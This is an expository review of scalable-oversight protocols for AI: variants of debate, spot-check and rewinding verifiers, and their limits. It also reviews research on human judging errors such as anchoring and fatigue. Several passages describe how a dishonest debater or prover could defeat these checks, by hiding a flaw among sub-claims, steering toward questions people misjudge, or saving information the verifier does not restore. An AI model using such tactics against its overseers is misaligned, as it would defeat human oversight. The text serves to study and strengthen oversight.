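### Letting the sceptical debater overwrite answers

Irving proposed a partial repair in May 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people make few systematic errors but that nobody knows where they are. In his notation, H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, which describes how often each question comes up. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to defeat it, under an additional rule that Irving calls Bob rejection.

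1. Bob chooses a set of questions. Formally, he chooses a classifier R, which returns 1 for a question in the set and 0 for any other.
2. The set may contain at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. If a question from the set reaches the judge, Bob may replace her answer with any answer he likes.

This gives Bob a lot of power, but he needs it to correct the judges' errors. If Irving's assumption is right, the questions that people get wrong form a set small enough for Bob to choose. When Alice's claim is false, an all-knowing Bob can choose exactly that set and correct every wrong answer. The debate then runs as if people made no systematic errors, so Alice loses wherever the errors are, provided that the underlying procedure is safe with judges who make no systematic errors.

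This hurts Alice when her claim is true, because Bob can then replace correct answers with wrong ones. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions of the permitted size.

The claim with eight necessary sub-claims has no such argument. If μ weights those eight questions equally and ε is one eighth, Bob can overwrite one answer, so Alice always loses. Now suppose a different claim needs any two of three lines of evidence, and each line needs any two of three observations. If all nine observations are sound, Bob has to overturn two observations in each of two lines, four in total. If μ weights the nine questions equally, Alice wins as long as ε is below four ninths.

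### A frozen copy of the debater

Bob can't write his set down as a list, because even if questions were only 100 bits long, the list would have to cover about 10³⁰ of them. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, instead.

1. The debaters receive the claim.
2. The system saves a snapshot of Bob's internal state. The saved copy is Cliff.
3. The verifier draws questions from μ and asks Cliff whether he would reject each one, to check that he doesn't reject too many.
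4. Alice and Bob debate. If Cliff rejects a question that reaches the judge, Bob sets the answer.

The system resets Cliff to the snapshot before every question, so he can't change his mind in response to the debate or to earlier questions. He therefore behaves like a fixed set, and Alice and Bob both know what he will do. The check in step 3 needs no human answers, so it can use a very large sample. If ε is 0.001 and the sample is a million questions, a permitted Cliff rejects at most about 1,000, and a Cliff who rejects 0.12 per cent would reject about 1,200, which is enough to detect the difference.

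Cliff's task is difficult because it requires working out in advance which answers Bob will need to overturn. During the debate, Bob knows which argument Alice has chosen, but Cliff has to be ready for every argument she could have chosen. Irving considered building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, perhaps by giving each branch a share of the permitted rejections. But the same question can appear in different branches, so their shares overlap, and a question might be rejected in one branch and accepted in another. Irving did not know how to solve this.

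He was also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power. Such debaters could use only sets that have an efficient description, and the set of questions that people get wrong may not have one.

### The distribution behind ε

Irving raises a serious objection to his own proposal: ε means little until someone specifies μ, the distribution of questions. μ could describe the questions people normally receive or those that trained debaters bring to them. Irving concludes that a good human record on ordinary questions is not enough for safety, because debaters could steer towards the rare questions that people get wrong.

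The damage depends on which distribution limits Bob's set. The table shows what happens if debaters with unlimited ability steer towards questions that are very rare in ordinary life.

| People are accurate on | Limit on Bob's set applies to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions | Bob can correct every error, so false claims lose. He can also overwrite nearly every answer in the debate, so true claims lose too. |
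| Ordinary questions | Debate questions | Bob can't correct all the errors, so false claims can win. |
| Debate questions | Debate questions | False claims lose, and true claims win if their arguments survive Bob's changes. |

The last row is clearly the best, and developers can find out which questions arise in debate by running the trained debaters. Developers would still have to assume that people answer those questions accurately, and further training could change the questions. A judge's past record may not help much. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI agents doing research are likely to make errors that don't resemble human mistakes, so a reviewer who is good at spotting her colleagues' errors may miss those of an AI agent.

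### Choosing ε without known answers

In a comment on Irving's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions people would have to judge have no known answers.

Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example by giving a team of experts extra time. If they also know μ, which he said is hard to know, they can use those answers to estimate ε. Suppose an ordinary judge disagrees with the expert team on 3 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If the team is wrong on 2 per cent, the judge's true error rate could be from 1 to 5 per cent. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the team share, which are the ones a persuasive debater would most like to find.

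Irving's other suggestion was that developers raise ε until the system stopped making progress on a task such as safety research, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It gives Bob as much power as the developers can tolerate, which may be much less than he needs. If the system stops being useful when ε is above 0.5 per cent and people are wrong on 2 per cent of questions, Bob can't correct most of their errors.

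Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, called for a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or manipulated, and the effect depends on the person and the task. Tiredness might scatter errors fairly evenly, while manipulation can push them all in one direction. He proposed that AI systems study these patterns and correct for them, but noted that they would already have to be aligned well enough to want to do that research properly.

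### Whether any argument would survive

Another example in Wei Dai's comment suggests that few arguments would survive Bob's changes. In it, the human judge is replaced with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them. For programs of exactly 100 bits, an ε of one in a million would let him change more than 10²⁴ answers. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

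Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was and asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the claim. Bob does in the version with Cliff, because the system takes the snapshot after the debaters receive the claim. Irving discussed the choice of ε in his reply but did not address the example.

The problem also arises without halting oracles. The argument with nine observations did well because μ covered only those nine questions. If μ gives equal weight to a million ordinary questions and ε is 0.001, Bob can overwrite a thousand answers, including all nine, so the spare evidence makes no difference. Alice would need an argument that draws on more than a thousand questions. Narrowing μ to questions about the claim would give her a better chance, but the developers would then have to know how accurate people are on that subject.

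If Bob had to choose his set before seeing the claim, he couldn't tailor it to the claim. The protection against false claims could still work, because a single set containing all of people's errors would work for every claim. But Bob would have to find all those errors in advance, which is even harder than Cliff's task. He might also win more debates by using his set against common true claims than by correcting rare errors.

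## The view that conclusions must not hang on single judgments

In Irving's proposal, a sceptical debater may overwrite some of the judge's answers, so a true claim wins only if its argument still holds when a few answers are wrong. Other theorists require such arguments from the start, with protocols that reject any argument whose conclusion would change if a small share of its sub-claims were false. This requirement is partly meant to guard against human error, but its role in the proofs is to let a verifier check a few answers instead of all of them.

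### Why a single prover cannot vouch for every computation

Suppose a computation consults an oracle many times, and a single prover must convince a verifier of the result while the verifier does much less work than running the computation would take. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no protocol achieves this for every such computation, even if it allows more messages or requires only computational soundness.

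Their proof uses a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer if the question is repeated. The answers are independent of each other, so the only way to learn one is to ask the question.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) represent the hard computation as a table of zeros and ones with m columns and 2ᵐ rows, where each entry is one answer from the oracle. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, much as a drug company might claim that one of its molecules passes every test. Once the prover names the row, anyone can check it by asking the oracle m questions. But if the row has 1,000 entries and only one is a 1, the verifier can show that the row fails only by looking up that entry, and 50 random lookups will miss it 95 per cent of the time.

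The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use some special feature of the computation or the oracle, and Chiesa and colleagues describe several. In debate, an honest opponent points to the 1. If the computation tolerates a few wrong answers, a spot check may be enough. The oracle could also digitally sign every answer, so that the prover collects the answers and the verifier checks the signatures without querying the oracle. For human judgment, signatures would save the verifier's time but not the experts'. An AI system can predict an expert's answer, but it can't sign for her, so she would have to answer every question herself.

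### Stability in prover-estimator debate

An honest opponent solves the problem only if he can find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from the researcher Beth Barnes in which he can't. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But he can't say which without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time, so Alice can win even though both debaters know she is wrong.

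The protocol gives Bob an easier job. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob states how likely he thinks each one is. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then splits that sub-claim, and they repeat these steps until a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

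Suppose Alice has hidden one false sub-claim among q, and neither she nor Bob knows which one it is. Bob assigns each sub-claim a 1/q probability of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q, and Alice now gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it.

Unfortunately, Bob can use the same move against a true claim. Suppose a claim needs 100 sub-claims, all of them true. Bob says that exactly one is false and that it could equally well be any of them. He now gives each sub-claim a 99 per cent chance of being true, which is nearly right, and the conclusion no chance at all, which is completely wrong. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only if her argument is *ρ-stable* at every step. Imagine any pattern of mistakes about the sub-claims in which each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The step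 is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such pattern,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

The mistakes may be coordinated, as Bob's are. In his example, ε is 0.01 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ must be at least 100. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this by limiting the overall probability of a mistake about each sub-claim, whatever happens to the others.

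Only the guarantee for true claims requires stability. If Alice defends a false claim with an unstable argument, Bob can still keep her reward low, using not much more compute than she does. But true claims with unstable arguments also lose, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false claims with unstable arguments. Alice needs only one stable argument for her claim, however many unstable ones there are, but for some true claims she may not be able to find one.

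The guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on which strategy Alice uses. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each step, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

### A debate that rejects sensitive arguments

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduced a simpler protocol that covers the same stable problems. In its example, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a false one. With a large number of papers, this chance is

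(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

She says 2/3 of the papers are in support, but she must be lying about at least 1/6 of the papers. A few random checks will probably expose her.

If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one false statement is enough to overturn the majority. Checking one of the 50 at random would catch a single false statement only one time in 50, so Bob has to check them all to be sure. The protocol lets him reject the argument for being so sensitive to a single error.

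1. Alice states her answer to the question.
2. She splits the question into sub-questions and answers each. The debaters have agreed in advance on a rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote. If her answers don't combine to the answer she gave, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the result is above an agreed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-question at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. It becomes the new question, and they return to step 2.
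5. After d rounds, a person answers the last question. Alice wins if her answer matches.

In step 3, Bob calculates the *fractional block sensitivity* of the conclusion, also called ρ because it is the smallest value for which the step is ρ-stable. Suppose Bob gives every sub-question a weight of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that all the sub-questions together can have under this condition.

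With 66 of 99 papers in support, overturning the majority takes 17 reversals. Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers in support, each must have a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

Bob then draws each sub-question with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing exactly her false answers would correct it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore draws a sub-question that Alice answered falsely with probability at least 1/ρ.

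| Alice's argument | ρ | Chance that one draw finds a false answer, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Needs two of three lines of evidence, claims all three | 1.5 | 67% |
| Needs a majority of 99 papers, claims 66 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Needs a majority of 99 papers, claims 50 | 50 | 2% |
| Needs all 99 papers, claims all 99 | 99 | 1% |

The debate catches a false claim if every draw picks a false answer, down to the human judge. With d rounds and a limit of ρ in each, the probability is at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose each question splits into 99 others, the limit is 4, and there are three rounds. People would have to answer 970,299 questions at the bottom of the full tree. In a single debate, a person answers one question, and the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. About 293 debates are enough to catch it with 99 per cent probability.

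Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her answers, not which of them are false. If the conclusion is a majority vote, a simple program could work out that dependence. In the debate of Irving and colleagues, he had to find the flaw himself. The same strategy also works for Bob against every dishonest Alice and on every question, which prover-estimator debate doesn't offer. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer all the sub-questions and keep each step under the limit.

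### Why no protocol can do much better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that the cost is close to the minimum. Suppose every step of an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. A checker may look at the whole tree, talk to Alice, and choose each question in the light of earlier answers. The checker represents an honest Bob and the judge working together. To give the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, it needs at least

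(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

human answers. For the debate with ρ = 4 and three rounds, 99 per cent reliability takes at least 63 answers.

The proof constructs two possible sets of human answers that lead to opposite verdicts. They differ only in answers that the checker rarely queries. Unless it queries one of these, it receives the same information in both cases and can't determine which verdict is right.

The total includes Bob's own questions. Doubly-efficient debate can therefore ask the judge a single question, because the debaters work through the whole tree themselves. The bound also treats human judgment as a black box, so a protocol that used some regularity in how people judge might need fewer answers.

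### One prover and a spot check

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea without a second debater. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the definition requires recomputing those questions after each change.

The version of their protocol with computational soundness works as follows.

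1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. After this, it can't change any entry without being found out.
3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to the result it claims.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts those questions to the oracle.
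5. The verifier accepts if all the answers match.

If ε is 1 per cent, the verifier asks 200 questions, even if the computation involves a million. If the claimed result is wrong, robustness means that more than 1 per cent of the recorded answers must also be wrong, because fewer errors couldn't have changed the result. The chance that 200 random checks miss every wrong answer is less than 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and repeating the protocol reduces it further.

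The version with statistical soundness requires more resources. The number of questions also grows with the number of stages in which questions depend on earlier answers, and the verifier's own work grows with the size of the computation.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, remove most of this overhead by letting the verifier save the AI system's state and restore it later, which is impossible with an ordinary suspect. Irving's proposal does the same with the frozen debater Cliff. After the prover has worked out its record, the verifier asks about one entry, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The prover doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its answers to fit one another. Its answers are as fixed as if it had written the whole record down in advance, so the verifier no longer needs a fingerprint.

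The new protocol uses no cryptography and is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It still needs only on the order of 1/ε questions. The prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation, and after a one-time preparation the verifier's work hardly depends on that size. But the guarantee fails if the prover can save information for later somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

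Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a program as the oracle, the same kind of digit classifier that Irving and colleagues had used as a debate judge. The largest computation consulted the oracle about 67 million times. The verifier typically needed about 76 questions to keep the chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. Such a small number suggests that the test computations were extremely robust, because 76 random checks would miss every wrong answer that rarely only if about 31 per cent of the answers were wrong. Few human arguments would still reach the same conclusion with that share of their judgments wrong.

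These protocols check answers uniformly at random, while Bob chooses his probabilities to suit the argument. If Alice claims two thirds of the papers as support, a uniform check catches a lie one time in six instead of one time in four, because a third of its draws land on papers she has already conceded. The single-prover protocols fix the whole computation in advance, whereas Alice makes up her sub-questions as she goes, and this difference matters once people make mistakes.

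### Checking few answers and surviving wrong ones

Like the other theorems about a human oracle, these results establish only what all the human answers together would imply, not whether those answers are right. They therefore do not show that a few human errors do no harm.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defines the correct answer to a question at the bottom of the tree as the human judge's answer, so the "false" answers that Bob looks for are those where Alice disagrees with the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also defines correct answers by human judgment and leaves systematic human error to future work. Both papers mention the fuzziness of human judgment as a reason to distrust sensitive arguments, but their proofs do not model human mistakes.

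Chen and colleagues say that human judgment is prone to error, so the result of a computation shouldn't change when a few human answers do. But the verifier in their protocol still rejects if it finds a single mismatch between the prover's answers and the oracle's. Guan and colleagues use the oracle in the same way. If an AI system must predict people's answers and is right 99 per cent of the time, it passes all of 200 checks only 13 per cent of the time, even if its conclusion is correct.

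A guarantee about human error follows from robustness, although these papers don't state it as a theorem. Suppose a computation would give the right result with perfect answers and tolerates up to 5 per cent of wrong ones. If people are wrong on 3 per cent of the questions that come up, their mistakes alone can't change the result. The prover's lies and people's mistakes together must stay within 5 per cent, so the verifier has to make sure that the record differs from people's answers in at most 2 per cent of places. With the formula 2/ε, this takes 100 checks instead of 40. If people are wrong on more than 5 per cent of the questions, no number of checks is enough to guarantee the right result.

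This protection works regardless of which judgments are wrong or why, so it covers systematic and induced errors as well as random ones. It does require a limit on the number of errors among the questions that are asked. In the single-prover protocols, a fixed procedure chooses the questions, although the AI system may have written the contract or research paper they are about. In the debate, Alice chooses them, and she could try to split her claim into sub-questions that people tend to get wrong.

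Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But suppose a conclusion depends on 100 answers all being right, and the overseer asks each question five times, which makes 500 answers. Three wrong answers to the same question, or 0.6 per cent of the total, still overturn the conclusion. The computation tolerates any two wrong answers, so ε is 0.4 per cent and 2/ε is 500, which saves nothing. Asking each question a thousand times wouldn't help either, because wrong answers making up about 0.5 per cent of the total could still overturn the conclusion. Repetition protects against random errors, but robustness against badly placed errors requires independent routes to the conclusion.

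### A majority with misjudged papers

The example from the published papers can be used to calculate how much human error a stable argument can tolerate. None of the papers includes this calculation, but it takes only simple arithmetic.

Suppose that just under half of the papers on a subject support a claim, and Alice says that two thirds do. She is lying about one sixth of all the papers. Now suppose the judge wrongly passes some of the papers she is lying about, and let η be their number as a share of all the papers. Bob's random check exposes Alice only if it lands on a false paper that the judge recognises as false, which happens with probability

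(1/6 − η) / (2/3).

With a perfect judge, this chance is 25 per cent. It falls to 17.5 per cent when η is 5 per cent, to 10 per cent when η is 10 per cent, and to zero when η is one sixth. The judge then misses every paper that Alice lied about, so repeating the debate never exposes her. If the judge instead missed each false paper at random one time in ten, the chance would be 22.5 per cent in every debate, and a few repetitions would be enough.

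The limit on sensitivity gives the judge this much room for error. Suppose the judge wrongly passes just 1 per cent of the papers. By her answers, a majority of the papers, about 51 per cent, now support the claim. Alice could list those papers, and every check would confirm her list. But ρ would be 0.51/0.01, or 51, so Bob would reject the argument under a limit of 4. To stay within the limit, Alice has to claim the support of at least two thirds of the papers, and the judge would have to make many more mistakes for that claim to pass.

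| Limit on ρ | Support Alice must claim, at least | Share of papers the judge must wrongly pass before a lie is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 11 | 55% | 5% |
| 51 | 51% | 1% |

So a rule that the proofs use to reduce the number of human answers needed also protects against wrong answers. A stricter limit gives more protection.

The opposite mistake hurts an honest Alice. Suppose two thirds of the papers really do support the claim, and she says so. The judge wrongly fails some of them, amounting to a share η of all the papers. Alice then loses a check with probability

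η / (2/3).

An honest Alice would lose 7.5 per cent of checks when η is 5 per cent, and 25 per cent when η is one sixth, which is as often as a dishonest Alice loses in front of a perfect judge. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of mistake the judge makes may be unable to tell the two apart even at a lower η. If η could be as high as one twelfth, or about 8 per cent, in either direction, an honest Alice and a dishonest one might each lose one check in eight.

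Alice could try to avoid this by predicting the judge's mistakes and conceding those papers. With η at 5 per cent, she would claim only 61.7 per cent support. But this raises ρ to about 5.3, so under a limit of 4 she loses for being too sensitive. Raising the limit to 6 would prevent that loss, but a lie would then become safe at a 10 per cent share of mistakes instead of 17 per cent.

Longer debates leave less room for error. Suppose a debate has three rounds, with a majority vote and a two-thirds claim in each. A lie at the top requires lies about one sixth of the sub-questions, each of which requires lies about one sixth of its own sub-questions, and so on. The lies at the bottom can amount to as little as (1/6)³, or 0.46 per cent, of the questions there. A judge who is right about 99.5 per cent of those questions could therefore accept every one of these lies, if her mistakes fell in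 the wrong places. Designers can divide a debate into a few large steps or many small ones. Small steps are easier to judge, but each extra level multiplies the damage that a badly placed mistake can do.

Even random mistakes by the judge require a different rule for rejecting claims. With a perfect judge, an honest Alice never loses, so an overseer can run 293 debates and reject the claim after a single loss. If the judge wrongly fails 1 per cent of true answers at random, an honest Alice gets through all 293 only about 5 per cent of the time. The overseer would instead have to compare how often Alice loses with how often a liar would. If the judge also wrongly passes 1 per cent of false answers, an honest Alice loses 1 per cent of debates and a liar at least 2.5 per cent. Telling these rates apart reliably takes many more debates than the theorem suggests.

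### Arguments in which every step is necessary

The obvious objection to this approach is that many important arguments are chains. One wrong step invalidates a mathematical proof, and one insecure function makes a program insecure. For a chain of n steps, ρ is n, so checking a random step catches a single error with probability 1/n. The protocols then either save nothing over checking every step or reject the argument outright. They would reject most correct proofs and most of the evidence that a system has no dangerous flaw.

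*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replies that people should be suspicious of such arguments anyway when each step rests on fuzzy human judgment. There is a good deal to this, because small chances of error add up over a long chain. A protocol that accepted such a chain would reach a verdict that didn't deserve much confidence.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write their mathematical steps in Lean, where a computer checks each one, and use debate for the claims that depend on judgment and evidence. A chain of a million steps is harmless if a machine checks it without error. The paper describes this division as an optimistic hope, since every problem that matters would have to fall into one group or the other.

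Some of them probably belong to both. Whether a contract protects a client depends on every clause, and no computer can check whether a clause is fair. Alice can make her argument more stable by claiming less. If she says that all 1,000 clauses are sound, and the claim under debate is that at least 95 per cent of them are, then ρ is about 20 instead of 1,000. A few hundred human answers might settle that claim. But the client wanted to know whether any clause would ruin her, and she can't learn that from an argument that would still hold if 50 clauses were bad.

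The same paper gives an example from software. A programmer who can't prove that each line of a large change is correct can supply a wide range of tests, so that no single test has to be convincing. People often come to trust software this way, and passing the tests is reasonable evidence that the program usually works. It is much weaker evidence against a rare failure that none of the tests covers, which is the kind an AI system would leave in place if it were trying to cause harm later.

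How much this limits the approach depends on how many oversight tasks have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem. A study could take tasks that people already judge, such as reviewing a piece of research, and record how often reversing a few of the smaller judgments changes the final verdict. Reversing judgments at random would be easy, but to estimate ρ, the researchers would also have to search for the smallest set of reversals that changes the verdict, as a dishonest debater would.

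## Whether human errors are independent or shared

A majority vote removes only the mistakes that judges don't share, so its value depends on how many of their mistakes they share when nobody is trying to mislead them. Much of the evidence comes from courts, where trained professionals decide many similar cases and leave records.

### What a shared blind spot does to nine judges

Suppose nine judges each get 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time.

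Now suppose all nine judges share a blind spot, so that every one of them is always wrong on the same tenth of the questions. Each judge still errs on 20 per cent of questions overall, so she errs on 11 per cent of those outside the blind spot. The majority is wrong on the whole blind spot and on about 0.1 per cent of the other questions, or 10.1 per cent of all questions. With 99 judges, the independent panel would err less than once in a billion questions, and the panel with the blind spot would still err on a tenth of them. Each judge scores 80 per cent in both panels, so testing them one at a time wouldn't show the difference.

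A shared blind spot also makes agreement much weaker evidence that the judges are right. Unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges are wrong about four times in a million, compared with 24 per cent of the time for the nine with the blind spot, because those nine always agree on the questions they misjudge and often disagree on the others.

Statisticians summarise this with the correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the *effective number of votes* is

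n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary as much by chance as the panel's does. As n grows, it rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. With the shared blind spot, ρ is 0.44, so nine judges are equivalent to 2.0 independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to 2.2.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, caution that the effective number doesn't predict how often the majority is right, because that also depends on which judges share their errors. The middle row of this table shows why. Every judge in it errs on 20 per cent of questions.

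| Nine judges | Average ρ | Effective votes | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 9 | 2.0% |
| Four share a blind spot on a tenth of questions | 0.07 | 5.7 | 7.4% |
| All nine share that blind spot | 0.44 | 2.0 | 10.1% |

The four judges are a minority of the panel, but when all four are wrong, one ordinary mistake among the other five gives the wrong side a majority. This happens on two thirds of the blind-spot questions. The average correlation is a sixth as high as in the last row, yet the panel makes almost three quarters as many errors.

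### Disagreement on identical cases

Studies since the 1970s have repeatedly found that judges given the same case file often impose very different sentences. This variation is unfair to defendants, but it shows that much of judges' error is not shared. A judge may be consistently harsh, but in a panel drawn at random, such differences between judges behave like random noise.

People can also disagree too widely for a vote to settle much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used short language puzzles that 100 people had each answered. In the main set, people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At least 80 of the 100 agreed on only 179 of 1,000 items, whereas the simplest way to extend Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocol to fallible people assumes that at least 80 per cent agree on *every* question. Kohli deliberately included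 as many highly contested items as uncontested ones, so people may agree more on everyday questions. But these sentences are much simpler than contract clauses, and the reviewers in Ought's study also disagreed widely about single steps of an argument.

### Anchors

An anchor is a number that pulls an estimate towards itself even when it is irrelevant to the question. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average considered a criminal case. The prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. The "prosecutor" was a computer science student, and the judges knew that the demand came from a non-expert. Those who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, about a third of the difference between the demands.

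In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), legal professionals moved towards a sentencing demand even when the researchers told them it was random, and even when they had thrown the dice that produced it themselves. Expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. In the last of the four studies, arguments against the defendant came to mind more easily after a high number, which suggests how the effect works. The participants may have been reasoning carefully about a one-sided selection of arguments.

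Anchoring is one of the better replicated findings about professional judgment. In experiments, judges awarded more compensation after learning of a legal cap on awards, and a plaintiff's mention of an award on a court television show also influenced them. These experiments used invented cases, though, and a real trial gives judges much more information than a short case file.

The error model that fits anchoring depends on who sees the number. Suppose the right sentence lies midway between what the two demands would produce, so that each demand pulls a judge 4 months off, one up and one down. Suppose also that judges differ from one another for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 12 months. A panel averages its members' sentences. If all the members saw the same demand, the average squared error of a panel of n is

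4² + 12²/n,

because the shared pull stays whole while the differences shrink. If each judge instead received one of the two demands at random, the pull would shrink as well, and the average squared error would be (4² + 12²)/n. The table gives the square roots, in months.

| Judges | Everyone sees the same demand | Each judge's demand is random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
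| 100 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The anchor's effect on one judge is small compared with her other errors. But when the estimates of a hundred judges who saw the same number are averaged, their independent errors mostly cancel, and the anchor accounts for nearly all the error that remains.

Several oversight protocols have a debater state a numerical estimate before people judge the question, as debater A does in the caffeine review. If the people the verifier then polls have seen that estimate, it could shift all their answers in the same direction. The protocol doesn't require them to see it, so the designer can prevent this by hiding it. It would be harder to hide numbers that appear in a research paper the judges have to read.

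### Parole decisions and the distance from a break

The best-known evidence on tired judges comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which covers 1,112 rulings that eight experienced Israeli judges made over 50 days, mostly on parole requests. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, in three sessions separated by food breaks. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 per cent after a break. All eight judges were more favourable at the beginning of a session than at the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions exhaust a judge, who then falls back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner where he is.

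Critics soon proposed explanations other than tired judges. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people who took part in the hearings and reported that the order of cases was not random. The board tried to finish the prisoners from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

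Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed by simulation that a judge who never tires could produce a similar curve. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If a judge has a rough time limit for each session and doesn't start cases that look too long to finish, then with five minutes left, only 12 per cent of the cases that deserve a favourable ruling would fit, and 46 per cent of the others. Favourable cases are 36 per cent of the total, but they would be only about 13 per cent of those she starts at that point. The long cases she puts off open the next session, which raises the rate after the break. Every ruling in the simulation is correct, and the decline comes entirely from the order in which she hears the cases.

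This explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner simulated judges without that foresight, the drop was only about 15 per cent. It came from a slight tendency for rulings to resemble the one before, combined with the original analysis leaving out the last 5 per cent of cases in each session.

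The size of the original effect is also suspicious. Glöckner calculated that a fall from 65 to 5 per cent is more than twice what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. A study in 23 laboratories found almost no effect of mental depletion. In *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, Lakens argued that no known psychological process is strong enough to produce such a pattern, and that the finding should be dismissed unless someone can explain how one could.

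Two of the original researchers have since returned to the same parole system with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, including those at the ends of sessions. The share of prisoners who received parole fell from about 60 to about 30 per cent as a session went on. After adjustment for the judge, the lawyer, the offence and other circumstances, each later place in the queue lowered a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. Prisoners in later places were less likely to have a lawyer, as the critics had said, but the 11 other characteristics compared did not vary with the order of cases. The researchers also tested several predictions of Glöckner's time-management account and found little support for it as the main cause.

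The fall to nearly zero has therefore not held up, but a smaller decline has. The new study is not fully independent of the old one, because they share two authors and a setting. Evidence from elsewhere points to an even smaller effect. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) found that release rates declined modestly in the hours before lunch and dinner, across a large set of first court appearances in a big city.

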